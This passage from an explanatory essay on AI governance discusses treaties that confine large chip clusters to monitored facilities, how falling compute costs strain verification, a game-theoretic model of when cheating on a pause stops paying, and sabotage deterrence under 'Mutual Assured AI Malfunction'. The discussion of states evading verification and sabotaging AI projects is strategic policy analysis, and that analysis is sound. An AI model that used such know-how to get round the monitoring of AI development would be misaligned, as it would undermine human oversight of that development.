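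A treaty could reduce this risk by restricting how the follower uses its chips. Scher and colleagues would allow large groups of chips only in monitored facilities, where inspectors would check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. They also propose developing tamper-resistant controls on the chips. If these controls worked, the leader could supply computing power for running AI without helping the follower overtake it. A developer that wants to reach the frontier would gain less from such an offer than a hospital or a manufacturer would.

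The leader can offer a trailing developer a part in writing the rules without giving up any chips. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China the first seats on the agreement's governing council, even though China is behind. Other states could join later if they had enough power or particular influence over AI development. France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates would have no seat at the start, so their developers would have to accept rules written by two foreign governments. Negotiating through the G20 would give more countries a voice, but agreement would be harder to reach.

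Companies have different interests from governments. A national share of future benefits doesn't pay Cohere's staff or satisfy Moonshot's investors this year, so these companies may value an exemption until they reach the frontier more than a seat on a council.

### Proof that the others comply

None of these offers is worth much if the other side can cheat. The Los Angeles Times reports that senior American officials doubted in September that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement with China. A trailing developer runs a similar risk, because if it gives up its chance to catch up and the leader continues in secret, it ends up further behind than if it had never signed.

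Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Their proposed treaty would ban groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100-equivalent chips outside monitored facilities (16 H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025). Governments would have to find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and inspections, and then track every new one.

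Limiting chips is not enough if methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that took $10^{24}$ operations at the start would take about $4 \times 10^{21}$ after five years, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller groups of chips. The draft therefore also restricts research. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments would interview them and protect those who report violations.

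Gan's model gives a reason to expect verification to become harder over time. In its main example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1.0, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. Cheating gains a country 0.7 if it succeeds and costs it 1.5 if the other side notices in time and starts racing again. It stops paying when the chance of timely discovery reaches

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7+1.5} = 32\%.$$

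If one country cheats during the pause, the other has to notice before the cheater passes the frozen frontier. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to pass it. Because each side's computing power keeps growing, that time falls to 8.6 months one year into the pause and 5.7 months two years in. The two countries therefore need more and more monitoring to maintain a 32% chance of discovery, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them.

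Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this limit to nearly 32 months. At the original cost, the limit would be about 25 months if both sides committed to safety research and could verify it. The pause in Plan A lasts five years, longer than either limit. The payoffs are invented, so these figures are not predictions, but any long pause would face the same difficulty if computing power kept growing.

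The payoffs might also overstate how useful a secret advance is. In Gan's scenario, a follower that overtook the frozen leader would fall behind again after the leader restarted. Cheating would therefore benefit the follower only if the temporary lead was useful in itself, for instance in an attack.

A common ceiling is harder to police because the closer a follower is to the leader, the faster it can overtake by cheating. Once they are level, either side could take the lead almost at once. In Gan's example, an agreement between equals holds only if a cheater would need to get about seven months ahead to gain a decisive lead. A freeze that keeps a wide gap is easier to police, but the follower has less reason to sign it.

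### Sabotage as leverage

A follower that can neither catch up nor get acceptable terms might threaten the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, centres on this threat. According to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025), the paper argues that if one country tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would try to disable the project through cyberattacks or other sabotage. Expecting this, each government would hold back, much as the fear of retaliation deters nuclear attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They criticised a proposed American crash programme because it "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide."

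The threat would improve a follower's bargaining position. In the earlier example, the leader could expect 1.4 from racing, so it rejected an equal agreement worth 1. If the follower had a 40% chance of disabling the leader's project, that expected value would fall to 0.84, and the leader would accept equal terms. A follower could thus get closer to parity without building an equally capable model.

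Several experts at the research organisation RAND thought the strategy rested on optimistic assumptions. Developers can spread their computing over many places, so an attacker may have no single site to disable. States struggled to tell how close their rivals were to a nuclear bomb, and AI software is harder to observe. A government that misjudged a rival's progress might attack too late, or attack a project that posed no threat.

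Supporters of the strategy can answer that the largest training runs still need huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and that even an uncertain threat may deter a government. They can also point out that a rival who fears permanent inferiority may consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so discussing the limits in advance is safer. These replies are stronger for giant projects than for small ones, and they weaken if better methods let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips.

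The leader can make the same threat, and its better models may give it an advantage in hacking. An attack could also start the war that both sides wanted to avoid, as it sometimes did in the Intelligence Rising games. MIRI's draft would put sabotage under joint control. Its members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that was building superintelligence, and could eventually disrupt the work by other means. This would protect a compliant follower from a leader that cheats only if the other members were willing to act against the strongest member.
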